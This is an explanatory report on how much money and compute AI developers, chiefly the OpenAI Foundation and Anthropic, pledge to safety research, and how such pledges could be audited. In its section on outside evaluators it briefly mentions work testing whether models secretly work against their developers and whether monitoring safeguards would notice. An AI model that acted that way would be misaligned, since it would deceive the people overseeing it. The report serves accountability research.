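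Grant rules and acknowledgements show where a funder could influence research, but not whether it did. To measure that, a study would have to compare what funded and unfunded researchers concluded about the same models. It would also have to separate the effect of the money from the effect of selection, since a developer may prefer to fund people who already agree with it. Full public lists of applicants and grants would make such a study much easier, and the programmes could publish the grants without embarrassing rejected applicants.

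## Pledges of equity and foundation money

Developers' direct grants to outside safety researchers total tens of millions of dollars, while promises tied to shares in AI companies total tens of billions. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion in October 2025, and Anthropic's co-founders have promised to donate 80% of their shares. Far less has been paid out so far. By December 2026 the foundation had reportedly approved $1 billion in grants and paid several hundred million dollars. Research on the safety of AI models was probably a small part of both amounts.

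### Owning, promising and paying

A foundation is a nonprofit that holds money or other assets for charitable purposes and usually makes grants. If its main asset is a stake in a private company, its wealth is an estimate, typically based on the price investors last paid for a small number of shares. To pay a researcher's salary, the foundation has to sell some of the stake, borrow against it or get cash elsewhere.

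A promise to spend the stake doesn't transfer any money either, because the foundation still has to award and pay the grants. In December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation owned $167 billion, had committed $25 billion, had approved $1 billion and had paid a few hundred million, so a report could accurately have cited any of these figures.

### The recapitalization and the $25 billion

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization, a change in the mix of shares and other claims through which people own a company. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the foundation also received a 26% stake, which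 OpenAI valued at about $130 billion.

That month the foundation committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its name for reducing the risks of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that the foundation hadn't said how quickly it would grant the money, so its grants can't be checked against a schedule.

Like the compute pledge of 2023, the $25 billion is a fixed amount, while the total it is drawn from grows. It was 19% of the foundation's stake in OpenAI when the foundation made the pledge. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion by the end of 2025. The pledge was then 15% of the total. About $26.8 billion of that total was rights to shares, not shares.

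The $25 billion pledge would be a smaller share of the foundation's stake today. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the foundation still held 26%, its stake would be worth $325 billion, and the pledge would be less than 8% of that. New investors have probably reduced the foundation's 26% since 2025, so the pledge is likely to be a somewhat larger share of the stake than this estimate.

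### What the nonprofit spent before

OpenAI's nonprofit has changed so much that its yearly totals are hard to compare. The figures for 2018, 2019 and 2024 come from tax filings that the Associated Press examined in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (carried by WTOP).

| Year | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $51 million | All expenses |
| 2019 | $3.3 million | All expenses |
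| 2024 | $7.6 million | Grants |
| 2025 | About $41 million | Grants |

In 2018 the nonprofit was the research laboratory, so the $51 million included the cost of research. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, and the nonprofit's expenses fell by more than 90 percent. The research continued in the company, so the drop is a poor measure of how much OpenAI was spending on its mission. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the tax forms were not well suited to capturing this.

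According to Observer, the 2024 grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research. The first was presumably for the AI Safety Fund that OpenAI founded with three other companies, and the second may have been one of the Superalignment Fast Grants. Together they made up about 26% of the money granted that year, and other recipients may also have worked on safety.

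In 2025 the foundation gave away about $41 million, more than five times as much, and nearly all of it went to work other than AI safety. In December it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits for work such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025)). If the 2025 total includes all of those grants, only around half a million dollars was left for everything else, including AI safety. The company could still fund safety research from its own budget, as it did in 2026 when it joined the Alignment Project.

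### One pledge under three headlines

On 24 March 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the foundation, announced the first pledge with a time frame. He wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that the foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes.

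Observer's headline called the pledge a drive for AI safety and health. A day after the announcement, Fortune published Beaty (2026), *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, with a headline about the jobs that AI will destroy. WTOP ran an Associated Press story under a headline about ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. Each headline has some basis in Taylor's list, but a reader who saw only one could easily have thought that the whole $1 billion was for that purpose. The WTOP story lists life science and health research, and effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. It mentions AI resilience only when introducing the person who will run that programme.

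Taylor's wording is also less definite than the headlines. "Expects to invest" is a forecast, and investing could include things other than grants. Taylor wrote that the $1 billion includes early spending toward the $25 billion, so adding the two would count some of the money twice. The same applies to a later promise of $50 million for community groups, which the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes as part of the $1 billion.

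### How much of the billion is for AI safety

The foundation has announced amounts for five parts of its 2026 giving:

- **Alzheimer's disease:** $100 million, in April.
- **Jobs and the economy:** $250 million, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI prepares for AI’s economic shock*.
- **AI resilience:** more than $130 million, which the foundation was still finalising when it gave the figure.
- **Public scientific datasets:** more than $125 million, announced in September by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*.
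- **Community nonprofits:** $50 million for 163 organisations, announced in October in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

These add up to about $655 million, a fifth of it for AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to the foundation to run the AI resilience programme, set out its aims in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The $130 million figure for AI resilience comes from the Japanese edition, Zaremba's *AI 時代のレジリエンス*. The Korean edition, OpenAI Foundation's *AI 시대의 회복탄력성*, lists the four areas the programme will start with: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, keeping AI models under human control, and the effects of AI on young people.

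Only the third area is clearly AI safety research. Taylor described it in March as independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research on avoiding or detecting safety problems. Better detection of outbreaks would limit the damage if someone used AI to design a pathogen, but it would do the same for a natural outbreak, and it doesn't change the AI system. Work on young people is closer to the product safety work that companies used to assign to their responsible-AI teams.

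The table shows how the share changes with the definition. Its figures are based on a guess that the four areas of AI resilience get equal parts of the $130 million.

| Definition of AI safety | What it includes | Amount | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Model safety | $32.5 million | 3% |
| Wider | Model safety, pandemics and cybersecurity | $97.5 million | 10% |
| Loose | All of AI resilience | $130 million | 13% |
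| Loosest | AI resilience and jobs | $380 million | 38% |

The strict figure could be as high as $130 million if the other areas got almost nothing. The programme has probably grown since, because Zaremba wrote that more grants would follow. The five announcements do not cover about $345 million of the billion. Even if the foundation approved all of that for AI resilience, the programme would have $475 million, a little under half of the billion.

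I think these numbers justify neither a headline about "$1 billion for AI safety" nor dismissing the money. The $32.5 million that meets the strict definition would be about 17 times what the nonprofit gave to the two safety recipients in 2024, and nearly as much as the whole Alignment Project.

Some of the help may not be money. In a job advertisement, the OpenAI Foundation described a new programme to supply its grantees with "AI resources". The programme would get tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of a model) and model access from OpenAI, and might buy or rent compute. This could be worth more than cash to researchers who can't otherwise get access. But if the foundation buys the tokens from OpenAI, part of its grant money will go back to a company it owns a quarter of, and the value of the gift will depend on the price OpenAI charges.

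### What had been paid by December 2026

TMTPost's short Chinese news item *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI's foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and had paid several hundred million dollars of it. It cites the foundation's latest tax filing, but a filing for 2025 wouldn't normally cover grants made in 2026, so the numbers more likely came directly from the foundation. No outside auditor appears to have confirmed them.

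The foundation met its March pledge almost four months early if approving a grant counts as investing. If only payment counts, it had until March 2027 to pay the rest. Funders often pay research grants in stages, so the gap between the sums approved and paid is not a sign of bad faith. But it makes the money's use harder to follow, because TMTPost does not break down the several hundred million by programme.

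The community grants were unrestricted, and funders can usually pay unrestricted grants quickly. The AI resilience grants were still being finalised months after the March pledge. Safety researchers are therefore probably overrepresented among the recipients still waiting for money, though this is a guess based on the type of grant.

The foundation has completed one smaller pledge. In July 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million for nonprofits and community organisations. It awarded $40.5 million that December and the remaining $9.5 million the following year, to health organisations and a journalism institute. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied. The foundation chose recipients for the second $50 million faster, opening applications on 15 June 2026 and naming the recipients on 1 October.

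### Whether the foundation is too slow

*$1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this sum is too small. The foundation's leaders think superintelligence may come soon, so money that arrives in twenty years may be useless for the problem it is meant to solve. The post objects that the foundation committed the $25 billion without mentioning any planned share sales, and argues that the foundation would be doing its job only if it spent that much within two years.

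The figures support the critic. Spending $25 billion at $1 billion a year would take 25 years. Only health and AI resilience count toward the $25 billion pledge, and the announced grants in those two areas total about $355 million, or 1.4% of it. US tax law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. The rule doesn't cover every charity that calls itself a foundation, but for comparison, 5% of $167 billion is more than $8 billion a year.

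One decent reply is that the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024 and began 2026 without an executive director, and an organisation that tried to grow a thousandfold in two years would waste a lot of money. Another is that the field of AI safety would struggle to use billions at once, for the same reasons that a developer would struggle to spend a sudden jump in its safety budget well.

The foundation may also be unable to sell $25 billion of its shares. According to NTV, OpenAI had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted at the $1.25 trillion valuation. If investors are hesitating over that amount, the foundation would probably have to accept a lower price. It would also be competing for buyers with the company, which needs cash for chips. The same people decide for both the foundation and the company, which is one reason to take seriously the doubts about the foundation's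 independence that nonprofit leaders expressed in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

A stock market listing would make selling easier. Inside Philanthropy reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, with the timing undecided, and NTV reported that the listing is planned for 2027. Until then, the critic's request for a schedule of sales seems reasonable. The foundation could tie the schedule to the listing without promising a price.

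### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and each of its co-founders has pledged 80% of theirs. The company has also offered to match shares that employees donate to charity. The co-founders' pledge is not legally binding.

The value of a pledge made as a percentage rises and falls with the company's value. Hindustan Times reported that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and about $965 billion in May, and that analysts expected about $1.14 trillion at the listing. At those valuations, a co-founder with a hypothetical 1% stake would hold shares worth $3.8 billion, about $9.65 billion and about $11.4 billion.

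| Value of Anthropic | The company's 5% | 80% of a co-founder's 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $380 billion | $19 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $965 billion | $48 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1.14 trillion | $57 billion | $9.1 billion |

Anthropic's co-founders could probably keep their promise without losing control of the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that they will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. If that control doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they keep, giving most of those away would cost them only money, which removes one common reason for founders to postpone giving.

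None of this is pledged to AI safety. The company's 5% is for the public good in general, and a founder could keep the promise by giving the full 80% to malaria research. Hindustan Times also reports that the prospectus commits $200 million to studying economic change with governments, which is not safety research either. People close to AI safety still expect a lot of the money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote that the next $40 billion a year from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, depended on two stock market listings. Coefficient Giving had already given $36 million to Redwood Research, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

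I would not plan a research budget around the $40 billion, because it is a hoped-for sum that depends on other people's future wealth and is about 40 times what the OpenAI Foundation approved in eight months.

Anthropic has less excuse for delay than its founders. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion before the listing. It has promised far more than that to its compute suppliers, but it could fund safety grants now without waiting for anyone to sell shares.

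### Why pledged shares take years to reach a charity

Employees usually earn their shares gradually, often over four years, in a process called vesting, and they can't give away shares they haven't earned. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, grants an engineer 4,000 shares over four years. She pledges half, and Larkfield matches her one for one, so Larkfield could announce that 4,000 shares are going to charity. If she leaves after two years, she has earned only 2,000 shares. She gives 1,000 and Larkfield matches them, so charity receives half of the announced amount even though she kept her pledge.

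After a company lists, a lock-up agreement stops most insiders from selling their shares for a set period, commonly up to six months, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Anthropic listed in November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest offering in history, according to NTV. If its founders and staff accepted a six-month lock-up, most of them could not sell before May 2027. Lock-ups often allow gifts of shares, but the charity usually has to accept the same restriction, so it couldn't yet sell the shares to pay salaries. The OpenAI Foundation could face a lock-up too when OpenAI lists.

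Large holders then tend to sell slowly, since selling a big stake at once would lower the price for everyone, including the charity.

Many wealthy donors in the United States also use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that manages donations for other people. The donor puts in shares, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later. The law sets no general deadline for emptying such an account. A co-founder could move 80% of their shares into one in 2027 and truthfully announce that the pledge was complete, even if researchers received no grants until 2040. An advantage of the arrangement is that the donor can no longer take the money back.

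### A pledged stake whose price halves

Larkfield's founder owns 10 million shares at $100 each, worth $1 billion. She promises 80% of them to charity, and newspapers report an $800 million pledge. The price falls to $50 before she gives anything. She then keeps her promise in full by giving all 8 million shares, but they are now worth $400 million, half the reported amount.

She could not have kept a promise of $800 million, because at $50 a share she would have needed 16 million shares and she has 10 million. A smaller dollar pledge is safer, as the table shows for $400 million.

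| Share price | Value of 80% of her shares | Shares needed for a $400 million pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $1.6 billion | 2 million, or 20% |
| $100 | $800 million | 4 million, or 40% |
| $50 | $400 million | 8 million, or 80% |
| $25 | $200 million | 16 million, more than she has |

The OpenAI Foundation pledged a fixed $25 billion, or 15% of its $167 billion stake. If the stake had lost half its value, the pledge would have taken 30% of it, which the foundation could still have afforded, assuming it could sell at the quoted price. The value of Anthropic's pledges would rise and fall in proportion to its share price.

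Share prices do sometimes fall. NTV reported that OpenAI was about 20% behind its internal revenue target for the last quarter of 2026, and that many technology shares dropped sharply the day after the news. Anthropic's shares were flat.

The timing of the sale matters as much as the timing of the gift. If Larkfield's founder had given her shares at $100 and the charity had sold them that week, it would have had $800 million regardless of later changes in the share price. If she gave a small safety nonprofit shares worth $8 million, they would cover four years of salaries at $2 million a year. A nonprofit that sold at once could hire on the basis of four years' funding. If it held the shares and the price halved, it would have only two years of salaries, and it might already have signed contracts based on four.

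## How a resource pledge could be measured and checked

An accountant could follow the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion through its bank records. A share of compute is harder to follow, because the chips stay inside the company and can switch between serving customers and running alignment experiments within a day. Checking a compute pledge means measuring the developer's total compute, attributing it to projects, and classifying each project as safety research or something else. Most of the measurement and attribution can be done from invoices and software logs. Classifying the projects takes judgement, and the people who know enough to do it usually work for the developer.

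### Observing the total

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide, since they need buildings, electricity and suppliers. Gan also cites work on monitoring chips directly, which could verify compliance with rules about large training runs. Invoices are probably enough to check a pledged share of compute, but an auditor needs all of them because each supplier sees only its own part. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and has agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

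The auditor then has to decide which chips belong in the total. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI may not control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that these chips equal up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If a developer spent 6% of its own compute on safety, counting additional chips equal to a quarter of its fleet would lower the reported share to 4.8%. Leaving such chips out seems fairer, because the developer can't move them to research, but the pledge has to specify in advance whether they count.

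The choice of unit matters even more, because chips differ in speed. Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second. By that measure, one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equals about 0.66 of an H100, and one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips equals 2.53. If a developer gave its safety researchers a tenth of its chips, all Trainium2, while everyone else used GB200s, safety would have 10% of the chips but only 2.8% of the computing capacity. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers complained of a similar problem when they worked on the company's oldest cluster, and a simple count of chips would not have revealed it.

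### Attributing compute to projects

Developers share out their clusters with schedulers, programs that decide which job runs on which chips. Slurm, a common scheduler, can record who started each job, which account it belongs to, how many chips it used and for how long. If every job has a project label, adding up the alignment team's chip-hours is easy. Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for the one week it measured, so some of its jobs probably had no project label.

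These logs can miss or mislabel some work. AI agents now start jobs themselves, so each job needs to inherit the label of the agent's project. Researchers also use finished models as assistants, often on different machines from the training cluster. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that OpenAI's researchers spend around $600 a day on AI tokens. If that is per person, a safety team of 25 would use $75,000 worth in a five-day week, and the scheduler might record none of it.

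Safety researchers can't study a new model until the company has trained it, so a developer could argue that part of the training cost is a safety expense. An auditor should reject this argument, because otherwise a developer could meet almost any pledge by asking a few people to study its largest model.

### Why classification is hardest

A log records what a job ran but not why the company ran it, and many jobs serve both safety research and another purpose. A pledge could classify work by its stated purpose, by how the company later uses the results, or by whether the company publishes them, as the AI Futures Project proposes. In hard cases, whether work counts as safety research depends on which rule the pledge uses.

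| Work | Counts if the purpose is safety | Counts if the results never help train a more capable model | Counts if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Yes, if the company calls it alignment | No | Only the published experiments |
| Interpretability that speeds up debugging | Yes | Not once engineers use it on a training run | Yes |
| Tests of a model's hacking ability | Yes | Yes, until the tests become training tasks | Often no, because the tests could help attackers |

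Training a model to follow instructions closely fits the definition of alignment, since it gets the system to do what people intend. It also turns a text predictor into a product people will pay for, so a developer would do it without any concern for safety. Counting all of it would inflate the share credited to safety without adding any research. A reasonable compromise is to count experiments on when the method fails, such as whether a model learns to flatter the people who rate it, and leave out the training runs that produce the product.

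Interpretability research becomes harder to classify once it has practical uses. Goodfire, a company that makes tools for examining the inside of models, agreed in November 2026 to help OpenAI monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings. An engineer who uses such a tool to learn why a run went wrong might prevent a deceptive model or just save a month of compute, and the log entry would look the same in both cases.

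Whether work on a hacking test counts as safety research can change after the work is finished. A developer may build a test to find out whether a model needs stronger safeguards, then reuse the tasks to train the next model, which gets better at hacking as a result. The original label was accurate when the job ran but no longer is, so auditors need to be able to correct earlier figures, and the company needs to track where its test tasks end up.

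A developer with thousands of jobs to sort could have AI agents sort the obvious ones and leave the hard ones to people. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had AI agents do much of the analysis of their records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

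### What an auditable pledge would need

The written definition should come with worked examples like the three above and a default for unclear spending. The safest default is not to count it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy that will evaluate Anthropic's safety practices, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. This pledge shows why a definition is needed. If Anthropic's existing safety research counts, the company could reach $1 billion in a little over a year at its July 2026 rate. Anthropic is also paying Accenture for the evaluation, so both companies could count the same money.

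Researchers should label a job when they start it, before anyone knows whether the company is short of its target. Jobs without a label should count as non-safety work, so the company has a reason to label them. The company also has to define the denominator in advance, including the unit and whether idle time counts, so it can't change the definition after seeing the result.

An outside auditor doesn't have to read every job. Suppose the auditor picks *n* jobs at random, giving larger jobs a proportionally larger chance, and finds that a share *p* of them are safety research. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence, is about

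$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 sampled jobs and a true share of 15%, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell whether a developer has kept a 15% pledge. But a developer has little reason to hide safety research, so the auditor can draw all 400 from the jobs it claims as safety. If a tenth of those are mislabeled, the margin of error on that tenth is 2.9 points of the claimed hours, or about 0.4 points of the developer's total compute. People will still disagree about jobs that are hard to classify, but checking the rest takes few people.

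Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI adviser, has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent safety audits. He told Fortune (2026) that startups or existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could do this work. Accountants would be good at the first two steps but would need help from AI researchers with the third. The auditor also needs some independence from the company. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside developers should have no other significant business with them. Accenture would struggle to meet that standard because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

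An outside organization has already reviewed a developer's internal claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers automated research. It released both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on how the two differed. An audit of safety compute could follow the same procedure, so that readers could see what the company changed in response to the auditor.

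Publishing the figures on the same date each year would stop a developer from choosing a flattering week. Developers could report them through the form hosted by OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, where they already answer a shared set of questions about how they manage risk, such as whether they use incident reports. A question about safety compute would fit there, although a company's own answer is not an audit.

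### A specimen account

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, pledged at least 15% of its chip-hours to safety research in each quarter from January 2027. Its first yearly account might look like this.

Larkfield's safety compute account for 2027 covers research into keeping AI systems under human control. It excludes jobs without a label and projects whose results Larkfield also used to train more capable models. The total includes all chips that Larkfield owns or rents and can redirect, including their idle time. In 2026, before the pledge, safety research's share of the total was 11%.

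| Millions of H100-equivalent hours | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 35 | 42 | 50 | 62 | 189 |
| Capability research, including unlabelled jobs | 40 | 48 | 64 | 78 | 230 |
| Safety research that counts | 16 | 19 | 21 | 31 | 87 |
| Safety research that also helped train models | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| Monitoring and security | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Idle | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
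| Total | 100 | 120 | 150 | 190 | 560 |
| Pledged share | 16.0% | 15.8% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 15.5% |

> *Auditor's statement:* We tested 400 jobs that Larkfield had labelled as safety research. We removed 2 million hours of an interpretability project from the third-quarter safety total because engineers had used a tool from the project to repair a training run. Larkfield missed its pledge that quarter and kept it in the other three.

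If the disputed project's 2 million hours had counted, Larkfield's third-quarter share would have been 15.3%, enough to keep the pledge. Checking only the yearly average of 15.5% would also have hidden the miss.

### A share pledge with shared rules: the 0.7% aid target

Governments have been measuring a pledged share of resources for decades. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid to poorer ones by the middle of the decade. A committee of donor governments at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had agreed on a definition of aid in 1969 and tightened it in 1972. To count as aid, money must come from a government, go to a country or international body on the committee's list, be meant mainly to promote development and welfare, and be a gift or a cheap loan.

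Donor countries report each aid project to the OECD with a code for its purpose, and OECD staff check and publish the figures. Aid is measured as a share of gross national income, which national statisticians calculate for many other reasons, so an aid ministry can't easily adjust that figure to improve its share. A compute pledge lacks these safeguards because the developer reports both the amount of compute used for safety research and the total.

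Shared rules for counting foreign aid have made it easy to see which countries fall short of the target of 0.7% of national income. In the OECD's preliminary figures for 2024, only four of more than 30 donors reached it: Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden. The group as a whole gave 0.33%. The United States, which gave the most money, never accepted the target and gave 0.22%.

Despite these rules, people still argue about what should count as aid. Donors may include the cost of housing refugees in their own countries during the refugees' first year, and Britain spent almost 30% of its aid budget this way in 2022. Critics object that this money never reaches a poor country. Defenders reply that it helps people from poor countries, who are just as much in need. Donors can also count some of the cost of teaching foreign students at their own universities.

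Loans caused a longer dispute. The OECD used to count the full amount of a qualifying loan as aid and subtract the repayments later. Since its 2018 figures, it has counted only the part that amounts to a gift, the size of which depends on assumptions about the interest a borrower would otherwise have paid. Critics think those assumptions are too generous to lenders.

Each of these disputes has a counterpart in AI. Refugee costs resemble product moderation, which a company has to pay for anyway, and loans resemble research that pays for itself by improving models. The aid figures are still far more useful than anything AI developers publish, because they list refugee costs separately and anyone who objects to counting those costs can subtract them. Developers could publish their disputed categories the same way. Unlike aid donors, though, they should not write the rules by which others judge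 them.

### What outsiders can use without access

Papers are the easiest output to count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected the research on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorted 80 papers into nine approaches and identified two more on which none of the three companies had published. A study like this can show which problems companies publish little about. It doesn't measure the resources behind the research, because a paper that used ten chips counts the same as one that used ten thousand.

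Shares of papers depend as much on definitions as shares of compute do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from five companies and six universities, or about one in eight. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% to 3% for the whole field of AI. The two figures cover different groups of researchers, and reliability includes a lot of ordinary engineering. Companies also choose what to publish, so a developer that publishes its safety research and keeps its capability research secret will seem to devote a much larger share of its research to safety than it does.

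Job adverts have the opposite bias, because companies have to publish them for commercial roles too. Epoch AI's daily archive of OpenAI and Anthropic adverts could show a fall in the share of safety openings within weeks. But an advert doesn't show how many chips the new employee will get, and a company that moves its own engineers into safety work, as Anthropic did in 2026, may not advertise those roles.

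In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, about 70% thought that safety research should get more priority than it did, but this was an opinion about the field, and most respondents didn't work for a frontier developer. An anonymous survey of a developer's own staff would be more useful if it asked how long they had waited for chips in the past month and whether managers had turned down their requests. Staff with grievances would be more likely to answer, but asking the same questions every year would still show changes. Kahn's sources described such refusals at OpenAI, but only after the team was gone.

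The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked Anthropic first with a C+, partly for its alignment research, and OpenAI second, partly because only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. The grades are a reasonable guide to safety practice in general, but a company could raise its grade by publishing such a policy, which takes no compute, while cutting its safety research.

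Epoch AI's estimates are the most useful for judging the size of a pledge. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres at the end of each year, and Epoch AI converted those figures into estimates of computing capacity.

| End of year | Power, gigawatts | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million |

The last figure could be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.19 million, although a separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending came out close to it. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker, since one of the main sources for its capacity is a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

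These figures allow a rough estimate of what OpenAI promised in 2023. If the compute it had secured by that July was about the 100,000 H100-equivalents it was running at the end of the year, the promised fifth was about 20,000. Running them for four years would take about 700 million chip-hours and cost $1.4 billion at $2 an hour, which is near Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024. The total fits the New Yorker's valuation of more than a billion dollars. The same 20,000 H100-equivalents would have been a little over 1% of OpenAI's capacity by the end of 2025.

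The estimate would be too low if many of the chips on order in July 2023 arrived later. Even if the secured compute was as large as everything OpenAI had running at the end of 2024, a fifth of it would be 80,000, or less than 5% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Outsiders can therefore say with some confidence that the pledge had become small relative to the company, though not how much of it OpenAI delivered.

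### What OpenAI's new evaluators may see

In September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. An employee with the right permissions could look up how the company divides its chips, so evaluators with that access might have been able to check the compute pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and thezvi quoted the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

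| Evaluator | What it will assess | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Training runs, for debugging and alignment | The inside of models, through its own tools |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with its records |
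| Transluce, an AI research lab | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results |

None of these descriptions mentions compute budgets, staffing or the 2023 pledge. thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. OpenAI has said the agreements support its promises under the White House Accord, which does not specify an amount of compute.

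The evaluators might still learn something by accident, for instance if a researcher mentioned that his team had no chips, but Apollo's terms would make this hard to report. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and it may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say if OpenAI declined to confirm something. Nearly everything the public knows about the Superalignment team's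 compute came from employees who talked to outsiders without permission.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees it had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Transluce will follow up in early 2027 by examining how test results affect decisions to release models. That is closer to examining how OpenAI runs itself, but it still doesn't cover the company's budget.

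OpenAI can't easily cite security as a reason to withhold its compute allocation from evaluators. It has already agreed to let some of them see source code, training data and unreleased models, which a competitor or thief would want far more than a short table of compute use. Commercial secrecy is a better reason for not publishing chip-hours, but an evaluator could check the logs and publish only the share of compute that went to safety research.

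Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to this. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits, but not compute allocation. Anthropic considers information about its compute too commercially sensitive to publish in full, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that this is partly why it offers evaluators deep access.

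METR's work at Anthropic covers risks, incidents and the company's practices. Checking the 6% safety share would arguably fall within that work, but neither organisation has announced such a check. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

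## Whether a pledge can be enforced

An auditor can show that a developer has missed its pledge, but only a court or a regulator can impose a penalty. No court appears to have ruled on an AI developer's promise of compute, staff or money for safety. The closest case is Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, which cited the 20% pledge.

| Route | Who can bring a case | What they must show | What they can win |
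|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | State attorneys general, and customers with losses | A practice likely to mislead the public | Penalties, repayment, court orders |
| Securities law | Investors and the US financial regulator | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors | Compensation, fines |
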